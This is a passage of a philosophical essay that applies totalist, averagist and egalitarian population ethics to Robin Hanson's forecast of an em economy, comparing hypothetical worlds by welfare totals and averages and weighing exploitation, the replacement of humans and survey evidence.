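A free em with a contract may still be exploited, even if it prefers its life to no life at all and the humans prefer being rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from mutually beneficial exploitation, which leaves both parties better off. Most philosophers who think the second kind is wrong attribute the wrong to some unfairness between the parties. An em's gratitude for being alive would therefore not settle whether it is wrongly exploited, even if bringing somebody into existence can count as a benefit.

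Philosophers disagree about what makes such a bargain unfair. Alan Wertheimer argues that a transaction is exploitative when its price differs from the one a hypothetical competitive market would produce. Ordinary em jobs at subsistence wages easily pass this test because competition drives the wages down, though slavery and fraud would fail it.

The economist John Roemer judges exploitation by what each side owned before the bargaining began. On his account, an exchange at a competitive price can still be exploitative if an unfair distribution of property left one side with no better option. Humans begin the em era owning all the capital, including every server and power station. A trillion ems then arrive, most of them with only their labour to sell.

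Was that distribution unfair? The humans, or their parents, built and saved for much of what they own, and they took none of it from ems, who didn't exist yet. But human children also arrive in a world that other people own, and few people conclude that nobody owes them a start in life. Copying complicates the question of ownership. Suppose a lawyer saves for twenty years and then lets a company scan her brain. The em remembers earning the money exactly as she does, but the account remains in her name. The law could divide the savings between them or leave everything with the human, though the em seems to have done nothing that would justify denying it a share.

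If ems are exploited, their employer may not be the one who profits. Under strong competition, an employer who doubled wages would have to run fewer ems or go out of business, because an additional em's work is worth only about what it costs. The surplus goes to the owners of scarce hardware, land and energy, who in M are mainly the humans. A retired teacher with shares in a data centre might never meet an em, but her income would depend on their work.

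*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares humans who live off AI labour to the small landowning class that, in most societies before the Industrial Revolution, owned almost all the capital, controlled politics and lived mainly on rents. The comparison fits M closely, since humans make up about 1% of its population. But the peasants on an estate would usually have existed whoever owned it, whereas a typical em exists because somebody expected to profit from running it. A defender of M might say that human investors make new lives possible, while an aristocrat takes from existing people.

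Most parents would firmly reject that defence if someone used it to justify living permanently on their children's wages. Creating someone on purpose usually increases what one owes them. The defence is stronger if an em can be financed only by paying it no more than its running costs, since with higher pay it would never have existed. In M, though, the humans could give up some of their gains and still be better off than in H.

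Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, raise the possibility that digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence, partly because mass-produced minds could together benefit so much from them. If ems have even ordinary claims to resources and influence, M fails Parfit's requirement of no social injustice, however voluntary the contracts are.

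Failing that requirement doesn't automatically make M worse than H. Parfit stated the repugnant conclusion with the qualification "if other things are equal", and a note to his 1986 essay gave injustice as an example of something that might not be equal. Huemer's proof is similarly qualified because it compares worlds only by their welfare. In his later restatement, *In Defense of Repugnance*, he asks readers who believe in goods and evils other than welfare to assume that these are the same across the worlds. They may differ between H and M, so someone who accepts every step of Huemer's proof could still think M worse if the way humans treat ems is bad enough to outweigh the extra welfare.

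### The choice of comparison

Hanson told his questioner on LessWrong that whether he favoured something depended on what it was compared with. M illustrates this well, because its ranking against H can depend very little on the ems' lives.

M contains 2,300 billion more units of welfare than H, with 300 billion going to humans and 2,000 billion to ems. Someone who thinks em lives have no value will still prefer M to H, since every human gains 30 points. Someone who thinks a trillion drab lives make the world slightly worse may also prefer M, if the human gains seem large enough. These two and a person who welcomes the ems for their own sake could all prefer M while disagreeing completely about mere addition.

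Comparing M with R separates these views. The humans are at 80 in both worlds, and in R unfeeling machines produce the same goods at the same cost. No human is better or worse off because ems exist, so the only difference in welfare is M's trillion em lives at 2. Someone who gives em lives no value must call the two worlds equally good, while someone who thinks drab lives make a world worse must prefer R.

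The harm to humans without assets is also the same with machines as with ems. Suppose R had the same owners as the variant of M, with 9 billion humans at 88 and 1 billion at 8. The billion would have lost their wages to machines instead of ems, and would be just as poor. They have a complaint about cheap substitutes for their labour and about how the owners divide the proceeds, but that complaint doesn't depend on whether the substitutes have feelings.

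Comparing M with R is a cleaner test of mere addition than comparing M with H, but it is still imperfect because M may involve injustice towards the ems. R has no such injustice, since an unfeeling machine has no welfare for its owner to neglect. The test improves if we imagine that the ems in M are free, had a fair start, and are at 2 for reasons that nobody could change. Anyone who still prefers R then can't be objecting to exploitation, and must think that the ems' existence makes the world worse for some other reason.

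The comparison between P and H meets all of Parfit's requirements directly, because the ems in P live too far from the humans for either group to affect the other. But P leaves out most of what is distinctive about the forecast, since its ems do not work for humans and its humans do not get rich.

R may be impossible, because anything that does all the work of a human brain may also have a human's feelings. We could still use the comparison to test principles, just as Parfit used Z despite its impossibility. But whether R is possible matters a great deal in practice. If people could build R, they could have all the human gains without creating any ems, and the case for M would have to rest entirely on the value of lives at 2. If they could not, they could get the human gains only by creating the ems, and H would be the relevant alternative.

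In his TED talk, Hanson said that whether an em would be conscious or "just an empty machine" was one of several questions he found fascinating but was going to ignore. An economist can ignore it because wages, rents and growth would be the same either way. But in the example, 2,000 billion of M's 2,800 billion units of welfare exist only if ems are conscious.

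## Totalism: more lives worth living make a better world

For a totalist, the value of a world in which n people have welfare levels w₁ to wₙ is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

which equals the number of people times their average welfare. The mixed world M scores 2,800 billion, of which 800 billion belongs to the humans. The human-only world H scores 500 billion, and R, with its unfeeling machines, 800 billion.

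M's total would still be higher than H's even if the ems' lives were slightly bad. If e is the average welfare of an em, M's total, in billions, is 800 + 1,000e. This is more than R's 800 when e is above 0, and more than H's 500 when e is above −0.3.

| Average em welfare | Total for M (billions) | M against R (800) | M against H (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,800 | Better | Better |
| 0 | 800 | Equal | Better |
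| −0.2 | 600 | Worse | Better |
| −0.3 | 500 | Worse | Equal |
| −1 | −200 | Worse | Worse |

### When human gains outweigh bad lives

The threshold for M to be better than R is easy to accept, because M is better exactly when the ems' lives are worth living.

The threshold against H is harder to accept. If each em's welfare is −0.2, its life is slightly worse than nothing. The hundred ems for each human then have a total welfare of −20, while the human gains 30. A totalist must therefore call M an improvement on H, even though a trillion people in M have lives that are not worth living and only the humans benefit.

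The figure of −0.3 is the human gain of 30 divided by 100 ems per human. With fewer ems, each em's life could be much worse and M would still beat H. With one em per human at −29, for example, the total would be 510 billion. A totalist treats the two cases alike, but many people who could tolerate a trillion slightly bad lives would object to 10 billion miserable servants.

A positive average can also include miserable lives. Suppose 900 billion ems are at 10 and the other 100 billion are at −70. The average is still 2, and M still scores 2,800 billion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the general version of this problem the "very repugnant conclusion", which is that enough lives barely worth living can make up for both the loss of an excellent population and the addition of any number of terrible lives.

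Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher and hedonistic utilitarian, accepts even this. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), he suggests that people recoil because they picture agony at every moment. A life can also reach a very low total by being mildly bad for many hundreds of years, and he doesn't find that version any more repugnant than the original. Anyone who still thinks intense suffering is special can give it extra weight and still add up everyone's welfare. As a crude illustration, if each point below zero counted three times, the threshold against H would rise from −0.3 to −0.1.

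For a totalist, R, with its unfeeling machines, is better than M whenever e is below zero. A totalist would therefore accept slightly bad em lives only if nobody could build those machines.

### Hanson's own evaluation

Hanson says that whether the em era is good depends on the criteria one uses. In the *Choices* chapter of *The Age of Em*, he describes a study of how people evaluate possible societies in 2050. Participants cared mostly about whether future people would be warm and moral, and very little about population, pleasure, wealth or poverty, so most of them don't seem to have been thinking like totalists.

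Hanson thinks the em world does well by the popular standard and by "utilitarian criteria of how many creatures find their lives worth living". He reasons that productive people tend to be happier, and that competition selects ems for productivity.

Counting creatures differs from adding up their welfare. M beats H by 101 to 1 on a count of lives worth living, but by 5.6 to 1 on total welfare. A trillion ems at welfare 1 would also rank above 900 billion at welfare 10 on a count, although the smaller group has nine times as much total welfare. Hanson may mean the phrase only as shorthand, but the difference matters if most ems are just above zero, because their world then looks far better by a count than by a sum.

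On Econlib (2016), Bryan Caplan asked Hanson to rate the present Earth and the age of em on a scale from 0 to 10. Hanson took the question to be about the value of the entire future. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop any AI and eventually die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches the em era. He rated the second future higher partly because he thinks a civilisation with ems has a decent chance of continuing further, so these ratings are not scores for H and M alone.

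### Huemer's proof, applied to M

Michael Huemer's proof of the repugnant conclusion, which went from a million people at welfare 100 to a hundred million at welfare 3, has three premises. The first is that "better than" is transitive. The second, which Huemer calls non-anti-egalitarianism, is that if two worlds have the same number of people, the one with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality is better. Parfit's paradox also relies on these two premises. The third is the Benign Addition Principle, that benign addition always makes a world better.

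The Benign Addition Principle is enough to rank M above H. M meets the principle's conditions because every human rises from 50 to 80 and every em has a life above zero. The variant in which a billion humans without assets fall to 8 does not meet them. Huemer supports the principle with a more basic one he calls Modal Pareto, under which one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest. The humans would prefer M because they are richer in it, and the ems would prefer a life at 2 to no life.

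The three premises together imply that M is better than R, though the Benign Addition Principle alone doesn't, because the humans are at 80 in both. Imagine a world M′ in which the humans are at 81 and the trillion ems at 1.9. M′ is better than R, because every human is a point better off and the added lives are worth living. M is better than M′, because it has the same population with a higher total (2,800 billion against 2,710 billion), a higher average and more equality. By transitivity, M is better than R.

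The average in M is about 2.8. A world where all 1.01 trillion people, humans and ems alike, were at 3 would be more equal than M and have a higher total and average, so it would be better than M, and therefore better than H. Someone may have welcomed M because it makes humans rich, but if they accept the three premises, they must also prefer this world, where those humans have dropped from 80 to 3.

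Opponents can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting a premise. Rejecting non-anti-egalitarianism means holding that equality can make a world worse, which almost nobody believes. Rejecting transitivity allows someone to prefer M to H, the equal world to M, and H to the equal world. Huemer points out that such a person would pay a little for each exchange and end up where they started, but poorer. Most opponents therefore reject the Benign Addition Principle, but they then have to explain how M could fail to be better than H when everybody in either world would prefer M.

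Huemer also argues directly that additional good lives have value. Most people want humanity to last longer, and they would care just as much about preventing a nuclear war if anthropologists discovered our species was older than they had thought. So later lives seem to add value no matter how many came before. Huemer sees no reason why extra lives shouldn't also add value when they are lived at the same time. On this argument, a trillion ems living at once are worth as much as a hundred successive generations of 10 billion people at the same welfare level.

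People may not value a long future only for the number of good lives in it, though. Many also want later generations to continue a culture, finish what earlier ones began, or make new discoveries. A trillion ems, mostly copies of about a thousand people, might do much less of this than a hundred generations would.

It is also unclear whether most people share the totalist's starting point. The economist Dean Spears reported that nearly three-quarters of the people he surveyed said there is a reason to create someone just because that person's life would be happy. But Aaron (2022) argues in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that confounding factors make the study invalid.

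### How bad is a life at 2?

Tännsjö thinks people find the repugnant conclusion hard to accept partly because they overrate their own lives. Someone might sleep for a third of their life, spend another third anxious, grieving or unhappily in love, and be quite happy for the rest. He suggests that such a life might come to about +1. In that case, a vast population at +1 would be made up of people like his readers rather than people living in a slum.

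Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, replies that our lives could get much worse and still be worth living. He once taught philosophy to mentally ill people at a day centre, and all those he talked to said their lives were significantly worse than before their illness but, with therapy and medication, still worth living. If their earlier lives had been barely worth living, they could not have become significantly worse and still been worth living. Petersen also says Tännsjö's argument addresses the wrong comparison, because showing that lives barely worth living resemble ours doesn't show that a huge number of them is better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

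Petersen's first objection seems strong, though people's reports about their own lives can't settle where zero is. If Tännsjö is right, ems' lives might still not be worth living, because if a comfortable human today is at 1, a slightly worse life could be below zero. Freedom from hunger and illness would raise an em's score, but long working hours might lower it. Summing up the book for Econlib in 2016, Caplan wrote that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish".

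The phrase "barely worth living" is ambiguous. Petersen distinguishes a life whose total welfare is just above zero from one in which each day's welfare is just above zero. The second kind can add up to a good deal of welfare over many years. An em that worked for two centuries would accumulate two and a half times as much as a human who lived 80 years with equally good days.

Huemer gives several reasons to distrust people's dislike of worlds full of such lives. They imagine living in each world themselves and naturally prefer the one where they would be happier. They also have trouble grasping large numbers and how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.

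Parfit (2016) accepted that people sometimes misjudge large numbers, for instance when they think about what natural selection can do in millions of years. But he denied that this explains why most people resist the repugnant conclusion. They believe that no number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones, and that belief doesn't depend on judging how large a number is.

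Another of Huemer's explanations is that we may easily mistake a life at −1 for a life at 2, because it is hard to weigh so many different goods and bads. If a forecaster made that mistake about ems, M's true total would be −200 billion instead of 2,800 billion, which would make M worse than both H and an empty world. So a totalist who finds this explanation convincing should have very little confidence in any ranking of M that depends on ems being at 2.

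### Replacing the humans

M is much less repugnant than Parfit's Z because it still has 10 billion people with excellent lives and still contains the best things in life.

But a totalist values those excellent lives only for the welfare in them. Removing the humans from M would take away 800 billion units of welfare, and adding 400 billion ems at 2 units each would make up the loss, at forty ems per human. If more ems than that were added, the world without humans would be better than M. Even the original trillion ems alone would have four times as much total welfare as H.

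The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a similar problem with his "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifice that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom repeat Parfit's observation that a single life millions of times better than ours is hard to imagine, but a very large population could have the same effect.

Caplan had also asked Hanson to rate an em era that ended in human extinction within a year. Hanson gave it 4.9, compared with 5 if humans survived. In a follow-up post on Econlib (2016), Caplan said that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. That is a fair point about the size of the harm. In M, the loss of the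 humans would remove more welfare than H contains. But Caplan also objected to the idea that ems could make up for the loss, which Hanson's scale allows.

This dispute is partly about consciousness. Caplan doubts that simulations would feel anything, and if he is right, a totalist would agree with him, because a world inhabited only by unfeeling ems would contain no welfare. Hanson answered that it was "bizarrely numerological" to care only about creatures made of the right kind of atoms. Tännsjö makes a similar point in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), arguing that a hedonistic utilitarian should count sentient beings rather than people. Someone who grants that ems are conscious and still sides with Caplan must think humans matter for some reason besides their welfare.

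A totalist need not approve of killing anyone. Tännsjö says that we ought to produce the better of two worlds, other things being equal, so long as we can do so without killing innocent beings, breaking promises or violating other moral constraints. This rules out a massacre but not a gradual replacement in which humans live long and happy lives, have no children, and leave their land to data centres. If there were enough extra ems, a totalist would have to call that replacement an improvement.

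Whether replacement would increase total welfare depends on what humans cost. If ems and humans live equally long, forty ems at 2 have as much welfare as one human at 80. At the earlier figure of $2 an hour for an em's hardware, energy and cooling, running those forty around the clock costs about $700,000 a year, so a human at 80 who lives on less than that produces more welfare per dollar. The totalist case for keeping humans weakens as ems' lives get better. If ems are at 50, as they might be on Hanson's account, 1.6 of them make up for one human and cost only $28,000 a year.

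Ems might be replaced in turn. *Dulling the Bite of Mere Addition*, a forum post, imagines unfeeling robots that produce all the wealth, which is used to run emulated minds. These minds' lives would not need to include any suffering, since nobody's work would depend on it, and this removes much of what people dislike about crowded worlds. But the post adds that someone maximising the number of happy lives would choose the smallest and cheapest minds capable of having them. If the hardware for a trillion ems at welfare level 2 could run two trillion simpler minds at 1.5, a totalist would prefer the latter.

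### Is repugnance a reason to reject a theory?

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, which many philosophers have treated as enough to rule totalism out. The 29 signatories, who include Tännsjö and Spears, also agree that the difficulty of avoiding the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive. They don't endorse totalism or say that the conclusion is true, and they disagree about why implying it shouldn't rule a theory out.

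Some of them think the intuition against it is unreliable, and others think "a life worth living" may have no clear meaning. Another argument in the statement is that the huge population may never be feasible, so a theory that implies the repugnant conclusion need not recommend anything repugnant in practice. Huemer had similarly argued that, past a certain point, crowding lowers welfare so much that the total falls.

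Ems weaken this reassurance, because adding one takes so few resources. But a totalist would not necessarily choose a trillion ems at subsistence. Suppose that doubling an em's budget would raise its welfare from 2 to 6. The same resources could then support 500 billion ems with a total welfare of 3,000 billion, instead of a trillion with 2,000 billion. Competition increases the number of ems until another copy stops being profitable, and there is no reason to expect total welfare to peak at the same point.

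Zuber and colleagues note that Parfit, late in his career, called his earlier reasoning a mistake because one can't reject a strong argument merely by saying that its conclusion is implausible.

One reader agreed with every claim in the statement but thought it odd to publish, because a list of distinguished names is not an argument and might discourage others from working on the problem. Spears answered that the statement takes a substantive position in population ethics. The critic is right that the signatures are no proof of totalism, but the statement also summarises arguments that readers can judge for themselves. Other critics hold that happiness can never compensate for independent suffering, and say that their views avoid the very repugnant conclusion. On such a view, 900 billion contented ems could not make up for 100 billion in torment.

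Two of the signatories, Budolfson and Spears, later went further in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022). They argue that every plausible theory implies the repugnant conclusion, including those that philosophers usually think avoid it. They say philosophers have looked at too few versions of the conclusion.

Even averagism can run into trouble when the new people join a population that already exists. Suppose a trillion people have lived at welfare 0. Adding 10 billion people at 100 raises the average to 0.990, while adding 200 trillion at 1 raises it to 0.995. An averagist must therefore prefer the 200 trillion drab lives. This happens only because the starting average was so low. In H the average is 50, and adding a trillion ems at 2 lowers it sharply even though every human gets richer.

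## Averagism: the mixed world is worse

For an averagist, the value of a world in which n people have welfare levels w₁ to wₙ is

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n

Average welfare is 50 in H and 80 in R, where unfeeling machines do the work. M has 2,800 billion units of welfare and 1,010 billion people, so its average is about 2.77. In P, where the ems live around a distant star and the humans stay at 50, the average is about 2.48. An averagist therefore ranks the worlds R, H, M, P from best to worst, while a totalist ranks them M, P, R, H.

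Humans barely affect M's average because they make up 1% of its people. Raising them all from 80 to 100 would add only 0.2. If e is the average welfare of an em, M's average is (800 + 1,000e) ÷ 1,010, which is above H's average of 50 only when e is above 49.7. The totalist's threshold was −0.3. But averagists needn't object to ems as such. Hanson's description of em life is compatible with a welfare level of 50, and at that level M's average would be 50.3, slightly above H's.

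### Choosing a world without knowing who you will be

The best-known argument for averagism goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. He proposed judging a society from the position of someone with an equal chance of being any of its members. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody can favour their own position. That person's expected welfare in each world equals the world's average welfare, so if they want the highest expected welfare, they pick the world with the highest average.

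In H, this chooser is certain to be at 50. In M, the chooser has a 1 in 101 chance of being a human at 80 and a 100 in 101 chance of being an em at 2. Hardly anyone would give up H for M, so the averagist's verdict on M starts to look like ordinary prudence.

But the argument assumes that the chooser will be born in whichever world they pick. Someone who is sure to exist loses nothing when a world contains fewer people. Most of the people in M have no such guarantee, because the trillion ems don't exist in H. Suppose instead that the chooser could turn out to be any of the 1,010 billion people in M, and that never existing counts as 0. The chooser then has a 1 in 101 chance of a life at 50 in H, so H is worth about 0.5. R is worth 0.8 and M is still worth 2.77. This ranking matches the totalist one because each value is a world's total divided by the same 1,010 billion.

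The second version of the veil has its own problem, because it treats never existing as a life at 0, and many philosophers deny that the two are comparable. But the first version assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether the ems' existence counts in M's favour. The veil works well for deciding how a fixed group should share what it has, but we can't use it to decide how many people there should be until we have decided who is behind it.

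Averagism also has a more direct appeal. The philosopher Kalle Grill, who defends a close relative of the view, thinks that adding one more future person at some unexceptional positive level has no value, although it does matter that future generations live well. Many people would say something similar about the trillionth em. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, agree that the intuition is common but deny that averaging captures it. If we average, an extra life has no value only when it is exactly average. A life slightly above the average makes things better, and one slightly below makes them worse. So when everyone else is at 80, an averagist thinks that adding an em at 2 makes things worse.

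Few philosophers are averagists. In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, Pressman (2015) described a near consensus that the view is absurd, but argued that we should accept it.

### Everyone gains and the average falls

Every human is better off in M than in H, and every em has a life worth living. But an averagist thinks M is 47 points worse than H, as bad as a world with no ems where every human's welfare had fallen from 50 to 2.77.

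An averagist must even prefer a world of 10 billion humans at 3, with no ems, to M. Compared with M, every human in that world has lost 77 points, a trillion people who were glad to be alive are missing, and nobody has gained anything. The averagist can answer that someone behind the veil would take a certain 3 over an expected 2.77, but this is true only because the veil guarantees that person a life in the smaller world.

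P shows the same thing. The humans stay at 50 and may never learn that the ems exist, but the score still drops from 50 to 2.48.

### Adding misery instead of mild happiness

Averagism implies what Gustaf Arrhenius named the "sadistic conclusion": it can be better to add people with lives not worth living than to add people with lives worth living. Two possible additions to R, which has 10 billion humans at 80, illustrate this.

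| Added to R | Total welfare (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion ems at 2 | 2,800 | 2.77 |
| 60 billion ems at −10 | 200 | 2.86 |

An averagist must prefer adding the 60 billion ems whose lives are worse than nothing to adding the contented ems. An em at 2 is 78 points below the original average and an em at −10 is 90 points below it, which is only a modest difference to an averagist. The contented ems are much more numerous, so adding them lowers the average more.

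Averagism implies that adding an unhappy person to an already miserable population can be an improvement. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, give the example of ten extremely unhappy people. Adding an eleventh who is slightly less unhappy raises the average, so an averagist has to welcome it.

One averagist reply is that rival theories are no better off. Pressman begins by observing that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications, and a totalist must accept 100 billion ems in torment if enough contented ones exist alongside them. This reply means that the sadistic conclusion doesn't automatically refute averagism, but it gives no reason to choose averagism over totalism.

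A more specific defence of averagism draws on a comparison in Tarsney and Thomas (2024), *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. On additive views, such as totalism, each life contributes separately to a world's value. As Tarsney and Thomas define them, these views can escape the repugnant conclusion only by accepting what they call the strong sadistic conclusion, which is that for any world where everyone's life is bad, some world where everyone's life is good would be worse. Averagism implies neither conclusion. If the 60 billion ems at −10 were the only people who ever lived, the average would be −10, and an averagist would rightly prefer a world containing only the trillion ems at 2. Averagism runs into trouble when either group joins people who are much happier, as ems would.

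A third option is to limit which lives the formula applies to. Grill recommends his own version only for possible future lives with positive welfare. Such a limit would keep an averagist from using the formula to justify the 60 billion miserable ems, though some other principle would then have to explain how bad their lives are. The limit wouldn't change the formula's verdict on M, because every life there is above zero.

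### What people say when asked

Caviola and colleagues found that some people do think in averages, despite these results. They ran nine experiments on how people judge populations, with 5,776 participants, and four of the experiments set total welfare against average welfare. American participants, recruited online, chose between imaginary civilisations on a welfare scale from −100 to 100. The researchers told them to assume that neither civilisation suffered from overcrowding or a shortage of resources.

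A strict averagist would be indifferent between two equally happy civilisations that differed only in size. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, with an average answer of 5.12 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. The preference weakened as the numbers grew, and participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion (3.71). They may still have worried about crowding despite the instructions, as some of their comments suggested.

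Participants clearly preferred 4,000 people at 60 to 6,000 at 40, although the totals were equal and a strict totalist would have been indifferent. Their average answer was 2.35, where 1 was a strong preference for the smaller group. Fewer than half realised that the totals were the same, but the result also held among those who calculated the totals correctly.

A third experiment made participants trade one against the other. The smaller civilisation always had 1,000 people at 100. Participants preferred 100,000 people at 90 to it, were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 were at 70, and preferred the smaller civilisation when they were at 50. They still preferred it when the larger one had a billion people at 50. They seemed to want a minimum average, and no number of extra people could make up for falling below it. M's average is far below any minimum they might have had.

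The last experiment directly tested mere addition. One civilisation had 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100. The other had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 less happy people, who lived so far away that the two groups would never meet. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think hard. In the table, 4 means that the two civilisations are equally good, and lower numbers mean that the one without the extra people is better.

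| Welfare of the extra people | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |

The 3.86 and the 4.17 are too close to 4 to count as a preference. When the extra people were at 10, participants thought the world would be better without them, even though they had explicitly accepted that a life at 10 is worth living.

Participants also leaned towards the higher average when everyone was unhappy. Given a choice between 1,000 people at −100 and the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90, they leaned towards the second. But when asked in general whether it is good for unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the average, participants said it was bad. About a third of those asked about unhappy populations gave a totalist answer to the general question and averagist answers to the concrete ones.

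People therefore seem to care about both totals and averages, and to rely on averages when comparing two populations. The experiment resembles M against R more than M against H, because the original people are equally happy with or without the extra people. An em at 2 has a life worth living but is worse off than any of the happy people in the experiment, so participants would probably lean towards R. The experiments are weaker evidence about M against H, because the extra people never made the original ones better off.

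This is weak support for averagism as a principle. People gave more weight to totals after reflecting, and their answers about misery contradicted each other. Reinstein, who summarised two evaluations that The Unjournal had commissioned, considered the work a strong start but wanted follow-up studies before drawing confident conclusions about what people in general think.

### Whom the average covers

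The scores so far include only the humans and ems in each world. An averagist has to say who else belongs in the average, and many answers are possible. In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Hurka (1982) discussed utilitarian theories that calculate happiness across all people and times in human history. According to Tarsney and Thomas, he identified three points on which averagists can differ, which together produce at least twelve versions of the view.

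One choice is between averaging whole lives and averaging how people are doing at each moment. If only the present moment counted, switching off the ems in M would raise the average from 2.77 to 80. Someone who averages lifetimes has no such reason to kill ems, because an em who dies early stays in the average with a shorter and usually worse life. (This version makes it important whether a copy that runs for a few hours counts as a whole life.)

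Another choice is whether to include the dead. About 100 billion humans have ever lived. Suppose that their average welfare was 5.

| World | Average without past people | Average with past people |
|---|---|---|
| R | 80 | 11.8 |
| H | 50 | 9.1 |
| M | 2.77 | 2.97 |
| P | 2.48 | 2.70 |

The order stays the same, but M now has a higher average than H if the ems' welfare is above about 8.8, instead of 49.7. If their welfare is 20, H has the higher average when past people are excluded, by 50 to 20.6, but M does when they are included, by 19.2 to 9.1. If historians then discovered that past people had been much happier than thought, with a welfare of 45, H would again have the higher average, by 45.5 to 22.8, even though nothing about the humans or the ems had changed.

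According to the "Egyptology" objection, if averagism were true, a couple might need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before they could tell whether having a child would make the world better. Parfit thought the Egyptians' lives were plainly irrelevant to that question, and it is hard to disagree. Tarsney and colleagues trace the objection to the philosopher Jeff McMahan in 1981, and credit Parfit with the Egyptian example that is now usually used to illustrate it.

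Grill tries to avoid this problem by averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages. The Egyptians' welfare then can't affect whether a child born today raises or lowers the average for its own generation. On this view, the em era would do limited damage because it would lower the average only for people born around the same time.

Tarsney and colleagues reply that some of our contemporaries are no more relevant than the Egyptians. They imagine an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child, and ask why it should matter to her how people were doing in Egypt, beyond an ocean nobody could cross. P raises the same difficulty. Suppose a human couple could have a child who would live at 5. In H the child would lower the average, and in P it would raise it. The only relevant difference is that P also contains ems around a distant star, and the couple may never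 hear of them.

Their other objection to Grill is more damaging. Suppose two people at 21 and 31 are born in one period, and a third person at 11 is born in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period, and all three people are one point worse off, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. Grill would have to call this an improvement, even though everyone is worse off. An ordinary averagist wouldn't, since the average over all three people has fallen from 21 to 20.

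### What happens when the background is very large

An averagist who refuses to split up the population must count everyone, which may include far more than 100 billion dead humans. Tarsney and Thomas worked out what follows if a very large background population exists regardless of what we choose.

Let the background population have average welfare c. Adding a group of people changes the overall average by

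(total welfare of the group − c × size of the group) ÷ (size of the group + size of the background)

When the background population is vast, the denominator is practically the same for any added group, so the numerator decides which addition is better. The numerator is the group's value under a critical-level theory, which counts each new life as its welfare minus a fixed level, here c. In a large enough world, averagists therefore rank outcomes as if each life made a separate contribution. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for "variable value" views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows. They also show that several egalitarian views come to rank outcomes as prioritarianism does.

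The background doesn't have to be very large to change the ranking of M and H. If its average welfare is 0, the two worlds tie when the background contains about 207 billion individuals, and M is better when it contains more. Humans alone fall short of this, but other animals may have welfare too. Tarsney and Thomas give a deliberately low estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct, roughly three million times the number needed for a tie. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons would cut the figure to about 10¹³, still almost fifty times the number needed.

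So an averagist who includes animals may have to side with the totalist about M. With a background this large, M beats H whenever the ems' welfare is above c − 0.3, so ems at 2 are enough if c is below 2.3. Tarsney and Thomas think the average for wild animals is probably close to zero, given how many die young, and it may well be negative. If c were −1, adding ems at −0.5 to R would count as an improvement, even though their lives would not be worth living. If the background were mostly advanced alien civilisations, c could be almost anything, and nobody on Earth could tell whether M was better than H.

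Averagists could refuse to count anyone whose life is already over. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better, and that it sets people with identical values against each other. In their example, two averagists, Clara and Tom, choose in turn. Clara must create either a person at 0 who lives now or a person at −1 who lives later. Once the person at 0 would be dead, Tom must add either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Clara has created the person at 0, Tom ignores that finished life and adds the person at 6. If she has created the person at −1, who will still be alive, he adds the three people at 5 because that raises the average more. Clara gets an average of 3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so she creates the miserable person to influence Tom. Both would have preferred a person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

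Even if we ignore the past, a background population might remain. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹² wild mammals will live in the next century, and that most of our choices will hardly affect how well they live. But an em economy that doubled every month probably would affect them, so this point is weaker for M than for ordinary decisions.

Averagists who do count everyone lose much of what made their view attractive. As the example from Budolfson and Spears showed, they avoid the repugnant conclusion when they compare whole worlds, but not when they consider adding people to a background population with a low enough average. If the background population is happier, they face the sadistic conclusion, which totalists never do.

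Averagists would also be easy to manipulate. Tarsney and Thomas imagine averagists in the Milky Way and totalists in the Andromeda galaxy, who can exchange messages but can't otherwise affect each other. The totalists create an enormous number of simple creatures with welfare near zero and send the averagists proof that the creatures exist. The averagists then favour whichever option has the higher total, as the totalists want. With no other background population, a little over 207 billion such creatures would be enough to make an averagist choose M over H. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty reason to reject averagism, since almost anyone is open to some kind of exploitation.

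## Egalitarian and prioritarian rankings

Total and average welfare don't depend on who has how much. If every human and em in M were at 2.77, the total and average would be the same as with humans at 80 and ems at 2. Egalitarians think the even version would be better in one respect, because in M almost everyone is far worse off than the 1% who are human.

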